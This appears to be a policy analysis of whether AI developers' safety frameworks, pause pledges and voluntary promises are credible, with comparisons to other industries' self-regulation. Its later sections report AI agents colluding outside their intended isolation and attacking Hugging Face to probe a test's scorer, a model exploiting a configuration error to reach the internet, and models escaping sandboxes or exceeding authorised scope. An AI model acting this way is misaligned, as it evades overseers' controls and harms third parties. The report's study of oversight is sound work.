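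A binding commitment changes what a company can do or will want to do later. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that limiting one's own options can be an advantage (summarized in *Conditional Recall*, 2025), but the other side has to believe the limit will hold. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies this idea to how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not exploit a decisive lead in AI. It distinguishes costly signals from "foreclosure guarantees", actions that make breaking the promise difficult or impossible.

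A safety framework doesn't take away any of a company's options, because the company keeps the model, the computers and the power to rewrite the policy. The closest thing to a binding commitment is a document that Senate Bill 53 requires the company publishing it to follow, such as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. A company that breaks such a promise risks a civil penalty as well as embarrassment. But it can still amend the document, so the law binds it only to the current version.

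### When keeping a promise pays

A company that weighs only costs and benefits will keep a promise if

chance of being caught × penalty ≥ gain from breaking it

Suppose a developer's tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, and that the promised safeguards would delay the release by three months. Ignoring the result is worth $100 million. If outsiders find out, the company will lose $400 million in customers, staff and legal costs. Detection must reach

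100 / 400 = 25%

If a developer has a 10% chance of being caught breaking its promise and the penalty is $400 million, the expected penalty is $40 million, which is less than the developer would gain by breaking it. Raising the chance of detection to 30% increases the expected penalty to $120 million, which is more than the gain.

Most of the penalty for breaking a purely voluntary promise is lost reputation. *Conditional Recall* notes that reputation works only with accurate monitoring and patient players. The $400 million penalty might be $100 million a year in lost business for four years. A company that expects one developer to win the whole market within two years would count only $200 million of that, so the chance of detection would have to reach 50% to deter it. If it expected the contest to end in one year, only certain detection would deter it. Companies that believe AI progress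 is about to become very fast therefore have the least reason to worry about their reputations.

Fines can add to the penalty for breaking a promise, but current fines are small compared with what a company might gain by breaking one. California's Senate Bill 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, which alone could not deter a violation worth $100 million to the company, even if the state were certain to discover it. The law is a stronger deterrent if a finding against a company also drives customers away.

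A shared list of risks changes neither the penalty for breaking a promise nor the chance of being caught. If all twelve developers list cyberattacks, outsiders are no more likely to learn that one of them ignored its own test results, and customers and regulators gain no new way to punish it. If outsiders did find out, the company might be more embarrassed to have neglected a danger that all its rivals recognise.

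A shared, measurable floor can raise the chance of detection. To catch the company in the example, outsiders have to see its test results, notice that it did not add safeguards, and agree that the results crossed the threshold. Suppose the first two each have a 50% chance and, because the threshold is vague, the last has a 40% chance:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 10%

If the company uses a common test with a fixed pass mark, nobody can dispute whether the model crossed it. This raises the last figure to 100% and the chance of detection to 25%, which is just enough. The required safeguards need to be equally clear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's standard for safeguards against misuse because it leaves very unclear what level of assurance would suffice. Outsiders can't easily tell when a company falls short of a standard like that.

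Anterola and colleagues claim only that common floors would let outsiders compare and audit thresholds now. The floors carry no penalty, so enforcement would need an oversight body with the power to audit companies and impose consequences.

A written promise can shift power inside a company, which the condition overlooks by treating the company as a single person who does the calculation. The promise gives safety staff a rule to point to when a product team wants to release early. Anthropic calls this an "internal forcing function" and says it pushed the company to develop better classifiers for blocking dangerous content about chemical and biological weapons. Employees can also detect violations that outsiders cannot see. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy lets staff report violations anonymously, gives the board quarterly updates on those reports, and rules out non-disparagement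 agreements that would stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. A company might therefore keep a promise that outsiders have little chance of checking, although the evidence that this has happened is mainly Anthropic's own account.

### Promises that depend on rivals

The gain from breaking a promise also depends on competitors. A three-month delay does little harm to a company if nobody else is close to releasing a similar model, but the company could lose its place in the market if three rivals are ready. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that competition erodes voluntary commitments because one company's weaker standards give the others a market incentive to follow. It rates several kinds of AI governance on six dimensions. Voluntary commitments are rated "failing" on four and "strained" on two, while the US Food and Drug Administration's oversight of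 AI fails on none.

The three best-known frameworks all address this pressure. OpenAI's has a section on marginal risk, the added risk from one more dangerous model when others already exist. The section applies if a rival releases a model at OpenAI's High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release could significantly raise the risk to everyone and limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements under the conditions described earlier, and it commits to sharing information showing that its safeguards remain stronger than the rival's.

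Fortune reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI introduced it in April 2025, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks. The conditions guard against a single large retreat but are weaker against a series of small ones, because OpenAI itself decides whether the overall risk has meaningfully risen. If several companies had the same clause, their small adjustments could add up to the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum warns about.

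Google DeepMind's claim that its measures work only if others match them is more plausible for biological weapons than for misaligned models. If five companies have equally capable models and four of them block every request about biological weapons, a terrorist can use the fifth, so the four companies' efforts achieve little. But each company that contains its own misaligned model removes one possible source of disaster, whatever the other companies do.

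Google DeepMind's rules partly reflect this difference. Its allowance for rivals' models applies when it judges the risk of misuse. The corresponding rule for automated AI R&D refers to the effectiveness of its safeguards and the model's own tendencies, and does not mention rivals. But in both cases, Google DeepMind can accept security for model weights below its recommended level if that security matches what others give similar models. If every developer followed that rule, they could all satisfy it with a level of security that none of them would recommend. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* makes the related criticism that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

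### Anthropic's pause pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risks acceptable. Many people read this as an unconditional pledge to pause, but it always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis by Williams and Freund, traces how the exception grew. The original policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that it was likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. In the second version, the exception applied whenever another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

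Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. Anthropic said that the overall risk from AI depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others continued, it argued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that the company felt stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone", and that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

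Anthropic gave three further reasons:

- **Ambiguous results.** The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would produce evidence strong enough to persuade governments and rivals to act. Instead, its models passed the quick biological tests without showing whether the risk was actually high. It supported a laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.
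- **Slow governments.** Anthropic had expected to coordinate with governments before the most demanding safeguards became necessary, but policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** RAND describes a level of security meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers. It considers that level "currently not possible" and likely to require help from the national security community.

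Williams and Freund report a fourth reason. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. This is the same effect as in the cheap-talk example. When reporting "high" would trigger more burdensome measures, the company's interests differ more from the public's, so it reports "high" less often. A strict promise can therefore make a company's own risk assessments less informative if nobody else checks them.

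The collective-action argument depends on what companies would do if their rivals held back. Suppose two developers each earn 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, and a developer that holds back alone earns 0. If racing against a cautious rival earns 2, each prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the other, and promises that depend on what rivals do can help them both. If it earns 4, each does better by racing whatever the other does, and such promises only provide an excuse unless somebody can detect and punish a breach. Anthropic's explanation describes the first case, but a company in the second case could give the same explanation, so outsiders cannot use it to tell which case applies.

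The new policy contains promises that depend on competitors. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams.

| Situation | Evidence Anthropic requires | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
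| All competitors are careful | Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed their protection, and delay as needed until it can |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | Strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and would cost Anthropic no more to adopt | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

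The condition about careful competitors is very hard to meet. If there were five competitors and each had an independent 80% chance of giving Anthropic convincing evidence, all five would do so only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 33%). The table leaves out the case that worries critics most, in which Anthropic has no clear lead and at least one rival is careless. In that case, Anthropic does not promise any delay on account of competitors. It still promises to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, to publish a report on its models' overall risk every three to six months, and to grade itself against a public list of safety goals that it calls nonbinding.

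Williams and Freund's first reaction was "rather negative", though they became more positive as they studied the details. They object that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the risks serious, and could have prompted others to act. A report that calls the risk unacceptable while defending the release will not have the same effect. Other companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and may now weaken their own promises without publishing reports like its new ones. They also argue that a company that blames a collective-action problem should campaign harder for regulation, since only rules that apply to everyone would solve it. Anthropic moved in that direction in June, when it proposed a law requiring developers to test for four kinds of risk.

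Williams and Freund compare three options for Anthropic. It could have kept the pledge and paused, and fallen behind as a result. It could have kept the pledge and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that each model added little risk. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why and add other measures. Williams and Freund consider the third option the best. They were less worried about the change than other critics, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

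That expectation counts against premise four. If specialists who follow these policies closely did not expect the industry's strictest promise to hold, the promise added little to the company's credibility. Semafor quoted a board member who contrasted the new flexible approach with "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, which works only because he cannot untie himself when he wants to. Anthropic can change its own policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company can publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Anthropic can also rewrite the appendix on competitors, which is still in the July 2026 version.

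### The case for early, imperfect promises

A promise that a company can easily revise is a poor commitment, but it may be a good way to learn. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends the early frameworks on these grounds. According to Williams and Freund, he later led the development of Anthropic's version 3.0, and so practised the approach he had defended.

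He begins with a dilemma about when to impose detailed rules on AI. Nuclear regulators can put numbers on the risk of an accident because they study a limited set of events that could damage a reactor's core. Drug regulators can run trials with predefined measures of health. AI could contribute to many kinds of harm, and there are no past cases from which to estimate how often they would occur. Mature risk management could take decades, and some of the evidence may not exist until dangerous systems do. If governments and companies wait, they may tolerate high risks for years, but detailed rules imposed too early may be badly designed and obstruct progress.

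Karnofsky proposes that companies develop safety policies the way they develop software, by releasing an early version, finding its faults and improving it. He therefore thinks critics should focus less on the lack of rigour in any one version and more on how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they list the important open questions and eventually resolve them.

Anthropic's changelog gives some support to this view, because it records lessons the company learned by trying its rules in practice. Anthropic found that comprehensive testing every three months made teams favour frequent evaluations over better ones, so it changed the interval to six months. It dropped a rule that testers should spend 1% of a model's training computation on drawing out its abilities, concluding that specific methods could become outdated. It also dropped a required sixfold buffer below each threshold,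 concluding that the science was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be.

However, a company under commercial pressure would make many of the same changes as one that is learning. One way to distinguish them is by the direction of the changes. Early guesses should be too lax about as often as too strict, so a company that is only learning should tighten some rules and loosen others. Anthropic has done both. It added thresholds for automated AI R&D and for help to state weapons programmes, but it also removed the two numerical rules without setting new numbers, and later dropped its pledge to pause. A company can also learn without being free to change everything at once. For example, it could revise its tests freely while binding itself to a notice period before any weaker safeguard takes effect.

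Karnofsky's argument is a good reason to want companies to publish early frameworks. But it also implies that companies will rewrite the promises in them, so outsiders have less reason to rely on any particular one. The longer records of other industries show when voluntary promises have held.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The main American trade association for chemical manufacturers responded at the end of the decade with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, safety and community relations. Members had to adopt the codes, but in its early years the programme had no outside certification and no explicit sanctions for companies that ignored them.

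In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, reduced its members' toxic emissions. They followed about 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. US law required plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so King and Lenox could weight the releases by toxicity and compare each plant with others of its size and industry. Dirtier companies were more likely to join. Emissions fell across the industry, but members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions, because some companies join a program for the reputation without making the improvements it calls for.

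Companies chose whether to join, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, corrected for this statistically, using data on about 3,300 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants outside the programme.

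A companion paper by the same two researchers, *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, found that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by about 69%. A possible explanation for the contrast is that the companies kept the part of the promise that served their own interests and was easy to see. An explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, while the neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution and few people notice a gradual increase.

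AI companies' promises are harder to check than those of chemical companies in some ways and easier in others. The researchers could detect the programme's failure only because the law required members and non-members to report the same measurements. No such record exists for AI companies' safety work, and a statistical comparison of about a dozen companies would be nearly useless. But journalists and researchers watch every frontier developer, while an unremarkable chemical company could hide among hundreds of others. Like chemical companies, AI companies may also keep some parts of their promises better than others, taking more care to avoid a spectacular breach than to maintain the quality of tests that nobody outside sees.

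### Nuclear operators and peer pressure

Self-regulation did much better in the American nuclear industry. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 threatened every company that owned a reactor, and by the end of that year the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *Hostages of Each Other* (Joseph Rees, 1994) explains how INPO worked. The operators were hostages of each other because another serious accident at any plant could have led the public and the government to close all of them.

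INPO inspects each plant roughly every two years with a team that includes staff from other operators. It grades the plant and shares the grades with the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting, where the head of a badly run plant has to face his peers. The grades also affect what operators pay for insurance. In the late 1980s, after regulators shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because control-room staff had been sleeping on duty, INPO sent the owner's board a scathing assessment of the company's management, and its top executives soon left. Across the industry, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s.

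INPO cannot take credit for all of that improvement. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and there was no comparison group of reactors outside INPO. Rees also stresses that the regulator made peer pressure effective. INPO could warn uncooperative operators of worse consequences because the Commission could close their plants.

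Several conditions that helped INPO are missing in AI. Most nuclear operators of that period were regional monopolies that did not compete for customers, so they could share their methods and recover much of the cost of safety through regulated prices. AI developers compete for the same customers and keep their training methods secret. Nuclear operators also knew fairly well what a safe plant looked like, since the US Navy had run reactors for decades. AI companies are less exposed to each other's failures. A disaster might bring strict laws for all of them, but a smaller incident could send one company's customers to another. Competing firms can supervise themselves with state backing, as American stockbrokers do through FINRA, but INPO is weaker evidence about whether they would do so without it.

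Peer review can also make an industry safer without giving outsiders much evidence that it is safe, whereas the argument about AI frameworks requires outsiders to have grounds for trust. INPO keeps its plant reports confidential, which helps operators to be candid. But the public could not check those reports and had to rely largely on the Commission's own inspectors.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

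The best experimental evidence concerns who chooses and pays the inspector. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants with high potential to pollute must have an annual audit by a private firm. Each plant ordinarily chose its auditor and paid it directly, so an auditor that reported bad news could lose the client.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative, which they describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They took 473 plants and randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system for two years. It changed several things at once:

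- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements to check them;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, but the repeated measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters cut back.

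The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because all 233 plants received the whole package. It does show that honest audits can change how the audited companies behave. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), a later experiment by the same four researchers, suggests that detecting more violations does little if no penalty follows. Doubling the inspection rate for some plants in Gujarat raised compliance only slightly. The extra inspections were random, so they found fewer extreme violations than inspections the regulator targeted itself, and the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

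The comparison with AI is weakest on measurement. An auditor in Gujarat puts a standard instrument into a chimney and compares the reading with a legal limit, and a second technician can repeat the reading. No instrument measures the probability that a model will help someone make a weapon, and two competent evaluators may disagree about it in good faith. There are also few qualified evaluators to assign at random, and only the company can give them the access to the model that they need.

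The conflict of interest is much the same, though. Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its risk reports in certain circumstances, by experts who are free of major conflicts of interest and can publish their criticisms. But Anthropic appoints the reviewers, just as the plants in Gujarat chose their own auditors before the researchers took that choice away from them.

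## Whether AI companies have kept their safety promises

AI companies have made public safety promises since 2023, so there is now some evidence about the fourth premise, that a company acts on the triggers it has named even when it loses something by doing so. That evidence includes how much the companies promised, which anyone can judge by reading their frameworks, and whether they kept their promises, which is much harder to see from outside. A company that promises very little can have a perfect record, so we can learn little from a good record without knowing what the promises required.

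### How much the frameworks promise

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, has produced the most detailed scoring of the twelve frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored each framework against 65 criteria from an earlier proposal, which adapts to AI the risk management used in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

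A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention, 10% if it barely acknowledges the subject, 25% for a partial treatment, and so on up to 100%. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will". One researcher made the initial scores for three of the four groups of criteria and another did the fourth, then two more checked them for consistency. Each group counts for a quarter of the total, so Anthropic's overall score is

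(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) / 4 ≈ 34%

This was the highest score among the twelve companies. OpenAI scored 33%, G42 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere had the lowest score, 8%, and the median was 18%.

The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling" by combining the best score any company achieved on each criterion. A company that copied all the provisions that earned those scores into its own framework would score 54%, three times the median.

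| Group of criteria | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| **Overall** | **18%** | **Anthropic, 34%** | **54%** |

The gap between the median and the ceiling is largest for governance, where companies can borrow practices from other industries. For risk analysis, even the ceiling is low, possibly because nobody has worked out how to do it well for AI. If a company calls a provision impractical, critics can fairly respond that a competitor has already put it in writing. But not every provision suits every company. For instance, a company that publishes its model weights cannot promise to monitor how people use them.

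Companies scored lowest on finding risks that nobody has listed yet. None scored above 10%, and most scored zero. Amazon and G42 mention that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and Nvidia may test for "emerging risks", but none of them commits to a process for finding new categories. A company could therefore keep every promise in its framework and still miss a new kind of risk.

Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept. Many use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. If a company promises to keep risk acceptable without defining the term, hardly anything short of a disaster would show that it had broken the promise.

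The frameworks score almost as poorly on internal checks. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer is 0%, and seven of the twelve frameworks score 0% on involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may work better for helping companies improve their own risk management than for helping outsiders hold them to account. This fits Karnofsky's defence of early, imperfect policies, but the frameworks give outsiders little to rely on.

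### What the scores cannot show

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' frameworks rather than their conduct, and they acknowledge that a company might do more or less than it writes down. They also checked whether a framework contains a provision, not whether the provision is any good, so a company could score well on thresholds by setting them so high that no dangerous model would cross them.

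Small differences between companies mean very little. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising one of them from 25% to 50% would change the overall score by

25 / 65 ≈ 0.4 percentage points

Three such judgements would be enough to put OpenAI above Anthropic, or Google DeepMind above Meta. Another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, because it also considered evidence such as safety research and reports on individual models. SaferAI discloses that it helped write the framework of G42, which came third. G42 may have had an advantage, because SaferAI's staff knew their own criteria for good risk management. The Anthropic policy with the top score, version 2.2, is no longer in force.

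The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than the frameworks. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six areas, using public information and what the companies supplied, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Anthropic came first with a C+, which eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives as 2.66, just below a B− (2.7 on the American scale). OpenAI followed with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01.

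The Future of Life Institute's grades for safety frameworks range from B− to F, with a median of D. Its grades for existential safety are worse, with six of the nine companies getting an F and none getting higher than a D+.

Some companies may have received low grades partly because they did not answer the institute's survey. NDTV reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, and Mistral objected that the index does not suit its approach of publishing models for others to modify. The institute also campaigns for stricter rules, so it is not a neutral judge. Still, its index and SaferAI's study used different methods and ranked the same two companies highest, and neither gave any company a high mark.

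### Promises that became weaker

WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the index's evaluators accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments. The evaluators also found that several companies, including Anthropic, had gradually reversed earlier bans on military use. Anthropic's removal of its pause pledge in February 2026 is the best-known change to a framework.

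xAI provides a more revealing example. A draft of its framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version of August 2025 did not. According to Stelling and colleagues, Grok 4's performance in cybersecurity tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. xAI may have had good reasons to drop them, such as finding that the tests were poor measures of danger. But the effect was that its final policy had no threshold for Grok 4 to cross, so nobody could accuse the company of ignoring one.

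Loosening a promise before it applies is different from breaking it, and companies do learn things that justify changes. Anthropic publishes a log of its revisions with reasons, so critics can at least dispute them. Stelling and colleagues point out that when a company doesn't explain its revisions, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a retreat. The effect is much the same for anyone deciding whether to rely on a framework, because either change removes protection they were counting on.

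### The White House and Seoul promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scores the fifteen companies that made commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in 2024. The researchers turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and looked for public evidence that each company had met it. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was only a little over 50%.

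The companies did worst on protecting the weights of unreleased models. The average score was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen got zero. The other five must therefore have averaged about

17 × 16 / 5 ≈ 54%

A zero here means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company protected its weights. The company may have protected them anyway, and it has reasons to keep the details of its security from thieves. The study is therefore better evidence of how little companies disclose than of how many broke their promises. The missing evidence is still a problem for the fourth premise, because outsiders cannot credit a company with keeping a promise on weights without evidence that it did.

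The Seoul promise to publish a framework is much easier to check. Twelve of the twenty signatories (60%) had published one by December 2025. METR lists six that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two partly complied. IBM summarised its existing AI governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Counting both as having kept the promise would raise the share to 70%.

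Several of the twelve frameworks were early or on time, but xAI had only a draft until August 2025, about half a year after the deadline. The signatories also promised to set thresholds and to be ready to stop development. Only eight of the twelve frameworks include conditions for stopping, so at most eight of the twenty signatories (40%) had published a policy with both thresholds and stopping conditions.

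Publishing a policy was an easy promise to keep, because it delays no product and costs a large company almost nothing. Even so, nearly a third of the signatories did not publish one. Anthropic and OpenAI had written their policies before the Seoul summit, so the promise was not why they wrote them.

### Late and missing safety reports

A promise to publish test results is harder to keep than a promise to publish a policy, because the results can be embarrassing and the report takes time to write. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but Stelling and colleagues note that the company released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests. xAI published one about six weeks later.

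In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), OpenAI promised to continue publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". A day earlier, it had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Google released the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it described as experimental, in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later.

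GPT-4.1 was not OpenAI's most capable model, so the explanation was at least plausible. Google's label is less convincing, because people could already use the model and it could have caused harm before the final version was released. In both cases the company interpreted a word it had chosen itself, and no outsider had the authority to overrule it.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face publicly disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents had probably carried it out.

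METR published its investigation of the agents' behaviour on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, also published a report on 26 August, according to Fortune.

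At the time, OpenAI mainly monitored the models its employees used and its largest training runs, which it considered the most dangerous. It acknowledges that it did not monitor all training and testing in which models could use tools, and the agents attacked from one of the unmonitored tests. After retrospective testing, OpenAI said it believed that the stronger safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident.

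OpenAI may not have broken its framework. The framework requires safeguards for models at the High level before large-scale internal use. It requires them throughout development only for models at the Critical level, where OpenAI had not yet placed any model. A test of an unreleased model could therefore be outside both rules.

The breach also exposes a weakness in conditional promises. A company that promises stronger protections if a model gains a certain capability has to notice when that happens. Constantin quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that with AI "you should expect the unexpected". A framework that requires stronger protections only after test results show they are needed assumes instead that the company can predict fairly well what its models will do.

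### Astra and the Critical threshold

The strongest evidence for the fourth premise is OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, a conclusion it had come to only the night before.

Further tests supported the concern. Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark for exploiting known software flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new set of 20 newer flaws, and Astra found and used two previously unknown ones. In expert-led tests, Astra also broke out of a well-protected web browser and took control of the computer. On 1 September, OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, its first model to reach that level.

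Here the framework had clear consequences, because it requires OpenAI to have adequate safeguards while developing a model at the Critical level, whether or not it plans to release the model. From 7 August the company monitored every use of Astra with tools and applied its strictest security rules to the work. Many training and testing jobs stayed paused until staff had moved them to safer systems. OpenAI also delayed parts of the release and limited the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. A company that wanted to avoid these measures could have called the first results ambiguous and continued testing.

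The decision to release Astra is harder to assess. OpenAI announced in a single post that the model was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient. AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that the release began two days later. The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it gives no figure. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That leaves about one attempt in twelve for other safeguards, such as classifiers and account monitoring, to catch. They may well catch nearly all of these, but OpenAI's leaders decided whether that was enough. Those leaders can reject the advice of the Safety Advisory Group, subject to oversight by a board committee.

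OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra less than three weeks after discovering that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The framework set the threshold and the response, but the breach may have made the company much more willing to apply them.

### The pauses and the shelved model

The breach affected training more directly. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experiments for longer. OpenAI said meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

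These pauses were expensive, but OpenAI made them because of an incident, to repair systems that had just failed. The evidence about Astra became a second reason to keep the largest run on hold.

One of the measures OpenAI announced in August aimed to prevent a model from reaching the internet through a single weak point. On 20 September, 33 days after the announcement, a model in training used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The company has since built a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI reacted quickly, but the error shows why a promise to install a safeguard is less reassuring than evidence that it works.

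OpenAI also dropped a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is better evidence of self-restraint than the pauses, because OpenAI acted on a test result before the model had caused a public accident. But OpenAI had tightened its alignment requirements after the July breach, so it is unclear whether the model would have failed under the spring standards.

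The case also suggests that good results for one model are weak evidence about the next. In September, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model yet. On very hard or impossible hacking tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding security systems in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. A company that relied on those results to judge Astra's successor would have released a model that failed its own test.

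### Anthropic's delay

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No threshold had triggered the delay, and Amodei said that no specific incident or concern had prompted it, according to an Associated Press story published by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He called six weeks a substantial delay because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

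Anthropic's framework probably did not require this. Its main promise to delay applies when the company has a significant lead, which is hard to claim when rivals are a few months behind. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with AI's help. That is close to the doubling in Anthropic's threshold for automated AI R&D, although the company compares progress with a different baseline. But crossing that threshold would not have automatically triggered a pause.

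The cost of the delay is also uncertain. Anthropic had gone public shortly before, and its share price rose by 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Other news could have contributed, and investors' opinions can change. If investors reward a delay, it is weaker evidence that a company would accept losses for safety, but it also makes future delays more likely because the company has less to fear from them.

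Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a similar reward in hiring. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies usually become more interested in the practice. This could give companies a reason to keep promises that recruits can see, but much less reason to run good internal tests, because recruits cannot check the quality of those tests before joining.

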